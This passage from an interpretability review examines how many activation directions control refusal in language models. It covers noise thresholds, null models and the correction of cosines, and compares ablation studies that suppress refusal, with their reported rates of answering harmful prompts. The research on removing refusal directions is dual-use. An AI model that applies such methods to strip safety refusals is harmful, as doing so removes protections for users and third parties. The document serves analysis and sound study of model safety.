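With ℓ = 10, the sample eigenvalue is about 32.8, which is above the edge, so we detect the component. But the squared cosine is 0.23 (a cosine of 0.48), so most of the direction we would use for steering is noise. To get a cosine of 0.9, the component would need a variance of about 90.

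The threshold of 5.5 applies to the true variance and the edge of 30.5 to the sample eigenvalue, but the two are easy to confuse. *EigenTrack* (2025), which uses the eigenvalues of activations to detect hallucinations, states that the population eigenvalue must exceed (1 + √γ)². In this example, that condition would wrongly rule out components with a true variance between 5.5 and 30.5.

Labels help a little. Suppose the component exists because 100 of the prompts are harmful and 100 are harmless, and the means of the two groups are 6 units apart. The variance along the component is then 1 + 3² = 10, as before. The error in the estimated difference in means has an expected squared length of 4,096 × (1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 82, so the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 6/√(36 + 82) = 0.55.

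### Where the noise model fails

In this example, a direction needs only about 0.13% of the total variance to count as real (5.5 out of 4,096). Real activations probably contain many directions of that size, because the length, language, topic and format of a prompt can each move thousands of coordinates together. These directions are real factors, so a retention rule is correct to include them, but they may have nothing to do with refusal.

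Dobriban's proof for the shuffling method assumes that the prompts are independent and that the noise is independent across coordinates, though the noise can be stronger in some coordinates than in others. We can't easily remove correlations in the noise before shuffling, because 200 prompts give a covariance matrix of rank at most 199, which is far too low to estimate how 4,096 coordinates vary together.

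Shared topics also make the prompts less independent than they look. An extreme case is a data set of 20 prompts, each copied ten times. The real sample size is then 20, and pure noise produces eigenvalues between about 177 and 234. Shuffling each coordinate breaks up the copies, so the shuffled data still give an edge near 30.5, and parallel analysis keeps all 19 components of noise. Prompts about the same topic also push the count up, though they are not exact copies.

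Topics can contaminate the estimated direction as well as the count. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores how well steering makes a model write about a chosen concept. They built each direction by subtracting the average over all concepts from the concept's own average. When they drew about 90% of the examples from one topic group, the direction had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583. A request's topic is often part of what makes it harmful, so choosing examples more carefully can't always separate topic from harmfulness.

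Shadowing is another problem, because the refusal direction may be strong enough to hide weaker ones. With the same 200 prompts, if one direction is spread evenly over the coordinates and holds a tenth of the total variance, shuffling turns its variance into noise and raises the edge from 30.5 to 33.9. A second component then needs a true variance of about 11.5 to be detected, instead of 5.5. If the first direction holds half of the total variance, the second needs about 40.

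According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026), existing versions of parallel analysis are still sensitive to large signals. One remedy is revised parallel analysis, a version of which *GENSTRAT* (2026) uses on a table of how strongly 12 language models play 50 games. The first factor explained 38% of the variance, above the 95th percentile for data with no factors (33%). The second explained 16%, below the 95th percentile for data with exactly one factor (18%), so the analysis supports one factor. For activations, the comparison data could similarly include the refusal direction already found, but the simulated noise would still need realistic correlations.

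### What to compare the activations with

A retention rule compares the data with a null model, meaning data that lack the structure of interest. Several null models are possible for activations, and the rule tests something different with each one.

| Null model | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each coordinate across prompts | The values at each coordinate | Do the coordinates vary together at all? |
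| Shuffle the harmful and harmless labels | Correlations between coordinates, overall mix of topics | Do the two averages differ by more than chance? |
| Shuffle category labels among harmful prompts | The same, within the harmful set | Do different kinds of harmful request have different averages? |
| Compare two harmless sets | Correlations, and differences in topic or style between sets | Is there more structure than between two ordinary sets of prompts? |

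The first is the standard null for parallel analysis, but it is the least useful here because we would probably reject it for any varied set of prompts, whether or not the model ever refuses.

Shuffling the labels keeps the correlations in the noise, so it is a fair test of the difference in means. Two groups have only one difference in means, so this test can show that a direction exists but not count any more. Counting more directions requires more than two groups, which is why the null for categories is useful.

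If every harmful prompt has a harmless partner on the same topic, the labels should be shuffled within pairs to keep topic balanced. *ParaGeo* (2026) uses this kind of null for speech, with 80 labels for how a sentence is spoken. It shuffles the labels separately within each sentence, because applying the same shuffle to every sentence would only rename the classes. The average cosine between matching features was 0.285 in the real data and 0.017 after shuffling, and none of 1,000 shuffles reached the observed value.

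Shuffling labels within pairs cannot show how many dimensions the uncentred harmful-minus-harmless differences have. Swapping the labels in a pair changes the difference d to −d but leaves d dᵀ unchanged, so the eigenvalues are the same after every shuffle. Shuffling can still test whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce.

Comparing two harmless sets addresses the question about refusal most directly. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ along eleven directions above the noise edge, while cooking and programming questions differ along ten. It would then be wrong to conclude that refusal has eleven dimensions. The result depends on which harmless sets we choose, so the comparison should use several pairs that differ in topic and style about as much as the harmful and harmless sets do.

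Interventions also need a null comparison, since damaging a model at random might change its behaviour. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, ablated random directions in Qwen models. This did not reduce refusal in most of them, but in the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, the share of harmful prompts answered rose from 0.22 to 0.45. Random directions are a lenient comparison because, in 4,096 dimensions, each contains on average 1/4,096 of the total variance, so ablating one barely changes the activations. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses a stricter control, random vectors that follow the covariance of real activations.

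### Correcting cosines for unreliable directions

Researchers often compare categories of refusal by measuring the cosine between their directions. Sampling error makes two estimated directions look less alike than the true ones, so a low cosine doesn't necessarily mean that the categories differ.

Psychometricians deal with the same problem when they correlate two unreliable tests, and their correction for attenuation carries over. Let r₁ be the cosine between directions from two independent samples of the first category, and r₂ the same for the second. Then

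true cosine ≈ observed cosine / √(r₁r₂).

Suppose separate estimates of the same category's direction have a cosine of 0.7, for both categories, and estimates from different categories have a cosine of 0.5. The corrected cosine is then 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71, which reduces the estimated angle between the two directions from 60 to about 44 degrees.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two directions are unrelated to each other and to the true directions. The samples used to measure r₁ and r₂ must also be the same size as those used to compute the observed cosine. If we estimate reliability by splitting a sample in half but compare categories using the full sample, the correction is too large.

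*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports cosines of mostly 0.4 to 0.6 between its categories' directions, each estimated from 32 prompts per class. If the reliability were 0.7, the corrected cosines would be 0.57 to 0.86, so the directions would still differ, but considerably less. Where they had enough data, the researchers drew independent sets of 32 and 32, which is a good way to measure reliability.

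However, most of their categories also share one pool of harmless prompts, which can make the directions look too similar. Suppose two categories have perpendicular true directions of length 16, with unit noise in each of 4,096 coordinates, and both use the same 32 harmless prompts. Each average has an error of squared length 4,096/32 = 128, so each estimated difference has a squared length of about 256 + 128 + 128 = 512. Both differences contain the same error from the harmless prompts, so two unrelated categories have a cosine of 128/512 = 0.25. With independent samples, each direction would agree with itself at 256/512 = 0.5, and the correction would then make the result worse by raising 0.25 to 0.5, because it treats the shared error as real similarity.

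Bootstrap tests, which draw repeated samples from one set of prompts, have a related weakness. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) resampled 256 prompts 64 times and reports cosines above 0.9 for refusal directions, except in the early and middle layers of fine-tuned Qwen3-8B models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. If the resamples are drawn with replacement and are as large as the original set, they all share that set's sampling error, so even pure noise would give a cosine of about 0.5. After correcting for this, a bootstrap cosine of 0.9 corresponds to about 0.89 between independent samples, but one of 0.7 to only about 0.57. High bootstrap cosines are therefore good evidence that a direction is stable, but middling ones overstate its stability.

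In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) studied emotion in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli built emotion directions from five speakers and compared them with directions built from another five. The anger direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other half, and 0.60 with the surprise direction. If surprise is about as reliable as anger, the correction gives 0.60/0.65 ≈ 0.92, so the two directions are nearly the same. The steering results fit this. When Kuli steered towards anger, a separate classifier gave the speech an average probability of 0.18 of being angry and 0.33 of being happy, and the happiness direction is also very similar to the anger direction. Yet a linear classifier on the activations distinguished anger, happiness and surprise about two thirds of the time, with chance at one third, so nearly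 identical differences in means don't show that a model fails to represent the distinction.

Kuli also found that roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions disappeared when the directions came from different speakers. The meaning of reliability therefore depends on what the two samples share. In biology, *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) treats agreement between random halves of the cells only as a check on sampling precision, and tests reproducibility by comparing different guide molecules that target the same gene. The equivalent test for refusal would estimate the direction for one category from two separately written data sets, since random halves of one data set share its topics and phrasing.

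### Large variance and control

Even a perfectly estimated component may have no effect on refusal. The variance along a direction u measures how much prompts differ along it, but the effect of u on refusal depends on how sensitive the readout is to it. A small step of size ε along u changes the readout by about ε gᵀu, where g is the gradient, a vector containing the readout's sensitivity to each coordinate. This change can be small or zero even when the variance along u is large. This is why PCA could rank topic above refusal in the earlier example with two harmful and two harmless prompts, although only the refusal coordinate affected the model's decision.

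Winninger's method ranks directions by gradients instead of variance. It trains a flexible classifier f to separate harmful from harmless activations, computes the gradient ∇f at each prompt, and takes the main eigenvectors of the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ, which are the directions along which the classifier's prediction changes fastest. This is closer to what we want, but the gradients belong to the classifier, and the language model's own readout may depend on other directions. On Qwen 3 8B, steering along the first direction induced refusal. The second did so for some prompts but soon produced nonsense, and the third and fourth had no meaningful effect. Winninger concludes that it is unclear how the eigenvalues relate to actual performance.

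*What Does Activation Steering Control?* takes gradients of the differences between the scores a language model gives to answer labels on multiple-choice questions. The subspace that these gradients span should contain the directions that affect the model's choice. But random vectors in this subspace had a much weaker effect than the part of the steering vector that lay in it, so the rank of a subspace doesn't tell us how many of its directions are useful for control.

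### How researchers choose the rank

Recent work on activations uses a wide range of rules, many of which have little to do with the psychometric ones. The simplest keeps a fixed share of the variance. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) keeps enough components to explain 90% and checks whether its conclusions change with one or three components. This check is valuable because the 90% figure isn't itself tied to noise or behaviour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses the smallest of 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions that captures 90% of the squared length of the gradients on validation prompts, or 16 if none does.

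Random-matrix thresholds are the method most similar to parallel analysis. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the range of noise eigenvalues as a reference for noise-like activations, and *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) uses the eigenvalues outside that range to choose which directions to keep when compressing a model. This suits compression, which should preserve topic and style as well, but the same threshold would overcount the dimensions of refusal because it would include topic and style directions.

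*Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models towards particular languages, combines a gap between successive singular values with a cap on the rank and a stability test, which measures how much the subspace overlaps with those from bootstrap samples. The test guards against noise, but a topic direction could pass it as easily as one that controls behaviour.

Other rules choose the rank by performance. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) keeps only the part of the activation inside a subspace and measures recovery, the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that survives. If accuracy is normally 90%, chance is 50% and the subspace alone gives 86%, the recovery is 36/40, or 90%. The paper reports the smallest rank found that reaches a chosen recovery, and describes it as an upper bound because the search may have missed a smaller subspace. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side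 of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tries ranks from 4 to 256, along with the full space, and looks for settings where no alternative gives both a stronger trait and more coherent text. The researchers chose two of the settings that qualified.

Xenos and colleagues look for a subspace where the target concept varies a lot and other concepts vary little, then project the concept's average onto it. They choose the subspace's rank by cross-validation, testing each option on held-out prompts. The selected ranks run from 1 to 32 and can differ between models for the same trait. For agreeableness, the rank was 2 on Llama-3.1-8B, 1 on Qwen3-8B and 32 on Gemma-2-9B. The subspace only filters the average, so the model is steered along a single direction whatever the rank, and the selected rank is not an estimate of how many dimensions agreeableness has. The rank also has little effect on performance.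 Fixing it at 32 for every concept lowered the AxBench score on Llama only from 0.78 to 0.75. When performance varies this little with rank, cross-validation can pick very different ranks for reasons that have little to do with the model's structure.

Wang and colleagues apply their definition of steering dimensionality to subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions. This is the most direct of these rules for refusal, but it becomes unreliable once ablation damages the model in other ways. On Qwen2.5-3B, ablating three or five dimensions started to make the responses incoherent, which lowered the score whether or not the extra dimensions affected refusal. When that happens, a levelling-off in the score doesn't show that the smaller subspace was enough.

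## How many directions do intervention experiments on refusal find?

Experiments that remove or add directions measure the effect on refusal itself, so a large component unrelated to refusal can't inflate the count. The counts still disagree. One study found sets of up to five perpendicular directions, each of which controls refusal on its own. In another, a model with 8 billion parameters answered most harmful requests only after three directions were removed. A third found that one direction is enough for harmful requests, but that even five don't give reliable control when the refusal comes from an instruction to refuse everything. Much of the disagreement arises because the experimenters counted different things, but some remains even when they apply the same method to the same model.

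### Directions that each work alone

Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction from average activations. Wollschläger and colleagues instead search for it by gradient descent. They start from a random direction, measure how badly it controls refusal, and adjust it step by step to reduce the error, without changing the model. The error is a weighted sum of three losses:

- The ablation loss is high when the model is still unlikely to answer harmful prompts after the direction is gone.
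- The addition loss is high when the model is still unlikely to refuse harmless prompts after the experimenters add the direction at one layer.
- The retain loss is high when ablating the direction changes what the model predicts on harmless prompts.

Without the retain loss, the search could settle on a direction whose removal stops refusals by disrupting the model in general.

The ablation and addition losses require target texts. Wollschläger and colleagues generated these with the difference-in-means direction, ablating it to get the openings of answers to harmful prompts and adding it to get refusals of harmless prompts. The search therefore rewards directions that reproduce the effects of the difference in means. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that training every direction on the same targets may make it harder to find distinct mechanisms.

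They tested seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A single trained direction suppressed refusal about as well as the difference in means. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the suppression rates were 80.3% and 79.7% on Llama-3 8B, and 75.7% and 76.2% on Qwen 2.5 14B. The trained direction had smaller side effects, lowering the TruthfulQA score by less on every model. Some of the drop in that score that Arditi and colleagues saw may therefore come from parts of the difference in means that aren't needed for refusal.

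To look for more directions, Wollschläger and colleagues extended the search to N perpendicular basis directions and all their non-negative combinations:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0.

They call this set a cone, and they want every direction in it to control refusal by itself. The coefficients can't be negative because adding a negative multiple of a refusal direction would work against refusal. At each step, they compute the losses for the basis directions and for random directions inside the cone, adjust the basis, and make its directions perpendicular again. They then draw 256 directions from each finished cone and ablate them one at a time.

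All the models had cones of up to five dimensions, but not every direction in them worked. In the Qwen 2.5 models, the worst sampled directions became much less effective as the cone's dimension grew, and in Gemma 2 2B, the worst directions became sharply less effective at five dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues also tried several sampled directions on each prompt and kept the most effective. Success rose with the cone's dimension up to four and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't support a larger cone, although the search may have failed to find one.

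The researchers were also lenient in choosing which cone to report. If each of the last 20 bases in training had at least one basis direction that failed, they kept the basis whose random samples worked best. A reported five-dimensional cone can therefore include basis directions that fail the test for belonging to it.

### How one dimension can produce a cone of five

A simple calculation, which Wollschläger and colleagues do not make, shows that this pattern is possible even if the decision to refuse depends on only one direction. Suppose harmless activations are at the origin, harmful prompts shift the activation along a unit direction u, and the model refuses when the component along u is large enough. Ablating a unit direction r that has cosine c with u removes a share c² of that component, and adding r raises the component c times as much as adding u would.

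Now place N perpendicular basis directions evenly around u. Each has a cosine of 1/√N with u, which gives the following values.

| Dimensions of the cone | Share removed by ablating a basis direction | Average share removed over the whole cone | Effect of adding a basis direction, relative to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

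If removing a fifth of the component is enough to make the model answer, every direction in the five-dimensional cone works. If it takes a quarter, the largest cone in which every direction works has four dimensions. As the dimension grows, the worst directions weaken much faster than the average one, as in the experiments. The effect of adding a direction also weakens more slowly than the effect of ablating it. This matches another result from the Qwen 2.5 models, where most directions in the larger cones still induced refusal when added, though many no longer suppressed it when ablated.

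The calculation shows that a five-dimensional cone is compatible with a one-dimensional readout, but it doesn't show that the cones in real models, which are much less tidy, arise this way. (Wollschläger and colleagues also searched for directions that leave one another undisturbed, a stricter test of whether the mechanisms are separate.) The experiments support the claim that these models have about four or five perpendicular directions that each usually work alone, but they don't suggest that anyone needs to remove more than one.

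### Removing several directions together

Winninger removed several directions at once, ranking them, as described earlier, by how fast a harmful-versus-harmless classifier's prediction changes along each one. The classifier compares each new activation with its training examples. After each round of training, the method uses the prediction's gradients to redefine the distance between activations, giving more weight to differences along influential directions, and refits the classifier. After about six rounds, the candidate directions are the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, ordered by their eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, ….

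Winninger then edits the model's weights so that the chosen layers write less along these directions. If x is what a layer would have added to the residual stream, it now adds

x′ = x − Σ (μᵢ/μ₁) vᵢvᵢᵀx.

Of the five directions, the edit removes the first completely and the other four only in part. If the third eigenvalue is a fifth of the first, for example, the edit removes a fifth of the component along v₃. Winninger chose partial removal to limit damage to the model's other abilities.

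The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each model answered. The Qwen3 models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, while the Qwen2.5 model is a non-reasoning model included for comparison.

| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
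| Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

On Qwen3 8B, intervening on one direction had little effect, but intervening on three suppressed most refusals. Winninger concludes that one direction is enough for small models but not for those with 8 billion parameters or more. However, the number of directions needed depends on what share of harmful prompts the model has to answer. If it has to answer half, one direction is enough for three of the five models, and Qwen3 8B needs two or three (Winninger did not test two). If it has to answer 90%, those three models need more than three directions, and the other two never reach 90%.

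The results for the 14B model don't establish how many directions refusal involves. Five directions raised its suppression rate only to 0.19, and Winninger could not explain why its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell. Refusal in this model may involve many more directions, or the method may have found the wrong ones.

Ablating up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged. Although this is a lenient test, it makes general damage a less likely explanation for the 0.73. The rates for the 1.7B model are harder to interpret because it was the only model in which random ablation also reduced refusal.

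The later directions seem to matter mostly in combination with the first. When Winninger ablated only the later ones, the effect was much smaller. Steering Qwen3 8B along the later directions also worked poorly, and the fifth did not induce refusal at any strength. Wollschläger and colleagues require a direction to both suppress and induce refusal, and only the first clearly meets that standard.

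Errors in estimating a single direction could produce this asymmetry. Suppose refusal depends on one direction u, whose components along the first four directions found are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and harmful prompts again shift the activation along u. Fully ablating the first direction leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the refusal component, while ablating the first three leaves only 4%. Yet adding the third direction raises the component only 0.4 times as much as adding u, so the experimenter may have to add so much of it that the text becomes incoherent before the model refuses. In this example, the experimenter would need three directions to suppress refusal even though the model uses one.

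A better search for a single direction would settle whether one is enough. Winninger tried the gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues, which scored 0.23 with one direction and 0.34 with five on Qwen3 8B. This is the best evidence that no single direction is enough for that model. But Winninger trained those directions with the model's reasoning switched off, so they may not have been the best ones for a model that reasons before it refuses. The same search also did much worse than the classifier method with five directions on Qwen3 4B, scoring 0.56 against 0.92, so its low scores are weak evidence that better directions don't exist.

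Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, report still higher counts. They fit a self-organising map to the activations of 4,000 harmful prompts. The map is a grid of points that adapts to the shape of the data. They subtracted the average harmless activation from each of the map's 16 points to get 16 candidate directions. They then searched for the best combinations of two to seven directions, ablating the directions in each combination together. On all eight models they tested, the best combination had five to seven directions.

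On six of the eight models, a substantial part of the improvement over the difference in means comes from using more than two directions. On Llama-2 7B, the suppression rate rose from 0% for the difference in means to 7.5% with two directions and 59.1% with seven. On Qwen 14B, it rose from 74.8% to 75.5% with two and 91.8% with six. On the other two models, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two directions give nearly all the improvement. The rate on Gemma 2 9B was 38.9% for the difference in means, 93.1% with two directions and 96.3% with six.

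The jump from one direction to two is hard to interpret because the single direction, the difference in means, was the only candidate, while the pair came from a 128-trial search over the 120 possible pairs of 16 directions. The best single direction of the 16 would be a fairer baseline, but the searches start at two directions. Many of the 16 are also similar to one another and to the difference in means, so Piras and colleagues may partly be removing the same direction more thoroughly.

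### The smallest subspace that controls refusal

Wang and colleagues define their count so that adding unnecessary directions doesn't increase it. For a subspace with k dimensions, let S_add(k) be the share of harmless prompts that the model coherently refuses when they steer along the subspace. Let S_abl(k) be the share of normally refused prompts that it coherently answers when they ablate the subspace. The steering dimensionality is the number t for which both scores satisfy

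S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t,

provided that the subspace with t dimensions gives reliable control. For example, if both scores were 40%, 70%, 92% and 93% with one, two, three and five dimensions, t would be three. The proviso matters because scores that stay at 10% for every k have also levelled off. But Wang and colleagues set no numerical standard for "reliable", so borderline cases are a matter of judgement.

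They studied two kinds of refusal. Safety refusal is the model's trained response to harmful requests, which they measured by subtracting activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones. Refusal on instruction occurs when someone tells the model to decline everything, including a question about nuclear physics. To measure it, they paired each harmless question with a refusing response and a helpful one, and compared the activations at the end of each. They used 200 pairs of each kind to extract subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

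They tested ablation on four sets of 50 prompts:

- harmful requests alone
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything

In both models, one direction was enough for safety refusal. Adding it induced refusal almost as well as any larger subspace, and ablating it suppressed refusal of harmful requests, even when the instructions told the model to refuse them. However, with 50 prompts, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the experiment could miss a small improvement from a second direction.

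Ablating the same subspace did little to suppress refusal when the instructions told the model to refuse everything. Since the models and the ablation were the same in both cases, this is good evidence that the two kinds of refusal depend on different directions. Similarly, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were problematic for other reasons, such as being incomplete.

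No subspace of up to five dimensions reliably controlled refusal on instruction. In Llama, steering mostly stopped improving after three dimensions, but ablation failed on all four sets of prompts. In Qwen, ablation changed how often the model refused but also made many responses incoherent.

Five dimensions chosen in this way were not enough, but that doesn't show that refusal has six or more. A better choice might need fewer, or no linear subspace might work. The way Wang and colleagues extracted the directions is a particular concern. They took the activations for safety refusal from the end of the prompt, before the model has responded, but took those for refusal on instruction from the end of a finished response, where they may reflect that a refusal has just happened instead of what caused it. A closer comparison would use the end of the same harmless prompt with and without the instruction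 to refuse.

### Whether centring explains the failure of PCA

Centring may explain why, as mentioned earlier, PCA failed to control safety refusal on Llama-3.1-8B while singular value decomposition succeeded. If m is the average of the harmful-minus-harmless differences d, and C is their covariance around it, then

average of d dᵀ = C + m mᵀ.

Singular value decomposition finds the main axes of the whole sum, while PCA finds those of C alone. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) gives the same decomposition for refusal, where the average that centring removes is exactly the difference in means.

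PCA probably failed because Llama's harmful prompts all shift the refusal component by a similar amount, so that most of it is in m and very little is in C. This is an inference, as Wang and colleagues note that PCA centres the data but do not test whether this caused the failure. It fits the evidence well, though, because they ablated the same range of layers with both methods, so centring is the only systematic difference between them for ablation. It also explains why averaging, which uses m directly, succeeded.

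Two further checks could test this explanation. If it is right, the first PCA axis should have a low cosine with the difference in means in Llama and a higher one in Qwen, where PCA worked. Adding m to Llama's PCA subspace as an extra dimension should also restore control.

### Why the counts differ

The studies use the word "dimension" for quantities that could all be correct for the same model.

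| Study | Models | Directions ablated at once | What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wollschläger and colleagues | 7 (1.5–14B) | 1 | Perpendicular directions that usually work alone | About 4 or 5 |
| Winninger | 5 (1.7–14B) | 1, 3 or 5 (later ones partly) | Directions needed for the model to answer half of the prompts | 1 on three models, 2 or 3 on Qwen3 8B, none found on Qwen3 14B |
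| Piras and colleagues | 8 (3–14B) | 2 to 7 | Directions in the most effective combination | 5 to 7 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 (3B and 8B) | 1, 2, 3 or 5 | Smallest subspace that both induces and suppresses refusal | 1 for safety refusal, none found for refusal on instruction |

The definitions explain why Wollschläger and colleagues can find five directions where Wang and colleagues find one, but not why a single direction works so much better in some studies than in others. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a difference in means in four of the same models as Piras and colleagues, and the two studies reported these suppression rates:

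| Model | Wollschläger and colleagues | Piras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 79.7% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 68.5% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.2% | 78.0% |

A stricter judge alone can't explain this, because it would lower the rates for every model. The two groups also used different harmful prompts, both to compute the directions and to test them, and they may have chosen different layers. When Piras and colleagues tried to repeat an earlier result on Llama-2 7B, they got 0%, while Arditi and colleagues had reported 22.6%.

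The 79.7% result for Llama-3 8B shows that one direction can suppress most of the model's refusal, although the 15.1% result alone would reasonably suggest that refusal takes more than one. One success is enough to show that a single direction can work, while a failure counts only against the direction tried. Evidence that a model needs several directions is therefore weaker than evidence that it needs one, unless the search for a single direction was very thorough.

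The standard for success also affects the count. Wang and colleagues accept any coherent response that doesn't refuse, even an unhelpful or incorrect one. Winninger also requires the response to provide harmful information, which makes it harder for any one direction to succeed. Winninger used two language models as judges, one more lenient than the other, and they agreed on 84% of responses. With that much disagreement, the number of directions needed for a model near the 50% mark could easily depend on the judge.

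The checks on side effects also differ. Wang and colleagues score an incoherent response as a failure, so an extra direction that damages the model lowers the score. Winninger measures general ability separately, on MMLU, so an extra direction can raise the suppression rate even if it reduces that ability. Wollschläger and colleagues use a retain loss to exclude damaging directions during the search.

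Winninger also built the training pairs from five collections of harmful prompts, including HarmBench, and tested suppression on HarmBench, so some test prompts may have helped determine the directions. Such overlap could favour larger subspaces, which can fit more peculiarities of the training prompts, but it can't easily explain a rise from 0.20 to 0.73.

### Model size and training

Two of the studies link the number of dimensions to model size, but they mean nearly opposite things by "more dimensions". Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family support cones with more dimensions. They suggest that a longer activation vector leaves room for more perpendicular directions that work. An experimenter would then have more single directions to choose from when suppressing refusal. Winninger claims that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions, meaning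 that one direction is no longer enough to suppress it.

The two studies also show opposite trends in suppression rate as model size increases. Using a single difference-in-means direction, Wollschläger and colleagues report 53.1% on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 76.2% on the 14-billion-parameter one. In the Qwen3 family, Winninger's figures fall from 0.80 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.06 at 14 billion. The low rate for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model may partly reflect weak answers, since a judge can mark an answer down for being useless even if the model didn't refuse. But one direction can suppress most refusals in a 14-billion-parameter model, so size alone doesn't explain Winninger's result.

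The way Qwen3 reasons may be part of the explanation. Winninger notes that these models tend to start their reasoning with "Okay" whether or not they go on to refuse. If a model decides during its reasoning, the activation at the end of the prompt may contain less information about that decision than in a model that refuses immediately. However, the smaller Qwen3 models reason too, and one direction worked well on the 1.7B version.

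*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) compared 24 models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters and found that their susceptibility to such edits varied, but not with size. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that newer models were not consistently more resistant to the removal of refusal than their predecessors. The results depended on the model family, the method and the test prompts.

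Training is a more promising explanation, and Labunets tested one version of it on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Many models learn from refusals that nearly all begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets argues that training on one repeated opening pushes the activations for different harmful prompts in a common direction, which makes refusal easy to remove.

Labunets measures how concentrated the shifts are using the stable rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues of the uncentred differences divided by the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 16 and 9, the stable rank is 25/16 ≈ 1.6. A value of one means all the differences lie along a single axis. Across several sets of 60 harmful prompts, the stable rank in OLMo-2 was between about one and three.

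Labunets then fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different opening words. For a fair comparison, Labunets tested each version at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings led to a higher stable rank, and ablating the difference in means then suppressed fewer refusals. This is direct evidence that training can change how well ablating one direction suppresses refusal, even when the model and the questions stay the same. The experiment used one small model and very few questions, and Labunets did not test whether ablating several directions would have restored the suppression.

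The choice of prompts can change the measurement without further training. When Labunets selected harmful prompts whose refusals had more varied openings, the stable rank rose in the unmodified model too, and ablating one direction became slightly less effective. Two studies of the same model could therefore disagree about the dimension of refusal because one used a more varied set of refusals.

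## Do several working directions show several mechanisms?

Wollschläger and colleagues found up to five perpendicular directions that each control refusal, and they conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive it. A mechanism here means a separate computation inside the model that could still produce refusals without the others. Perpendicular directions don't establish separate mechanisms in this sense. Changing an activation along one direction leaves its components along the others unchanged, but the same later computation can depend on several of those components.

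### Two working directions and one readout

The following example is not from any of the studies. Suppose that a model computes

readout = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

and refuses when the result is above 3. A harmful prompt produces the activation (3, 3), so the readout is 6/√2 ≈ 4.24 and the model refuses. Ablating the first axis leaves (0, 3) and a readout of 2.12, so the model answers. Ablating the second axis has the same effect. Ablating any non-negative mixture of the two gives 2.12 or less, because every mixture is at least as close as the axes are to the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), the direction that the readout measures. Steering works too. Starting from a harmless activation at (0, 0), adding 4.5 units of any direction in the cone raises the readout to at least 3.18, and the model refuses.

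This model has a two-dimensional refusal cone but only one readout. As calculated earlier, ablating one of N equal axes removes 1/N of the readout. The model answers once the readout has fallen by 29%, so ablating any one axis would work if there were three equal axes, but not if there were four. If a fall of 10% were enough, it would work with ten. The number of perpendicular directions that work therefore depends on how far harmful prompts are above the threshold, and it can be large even with only one mechanism.

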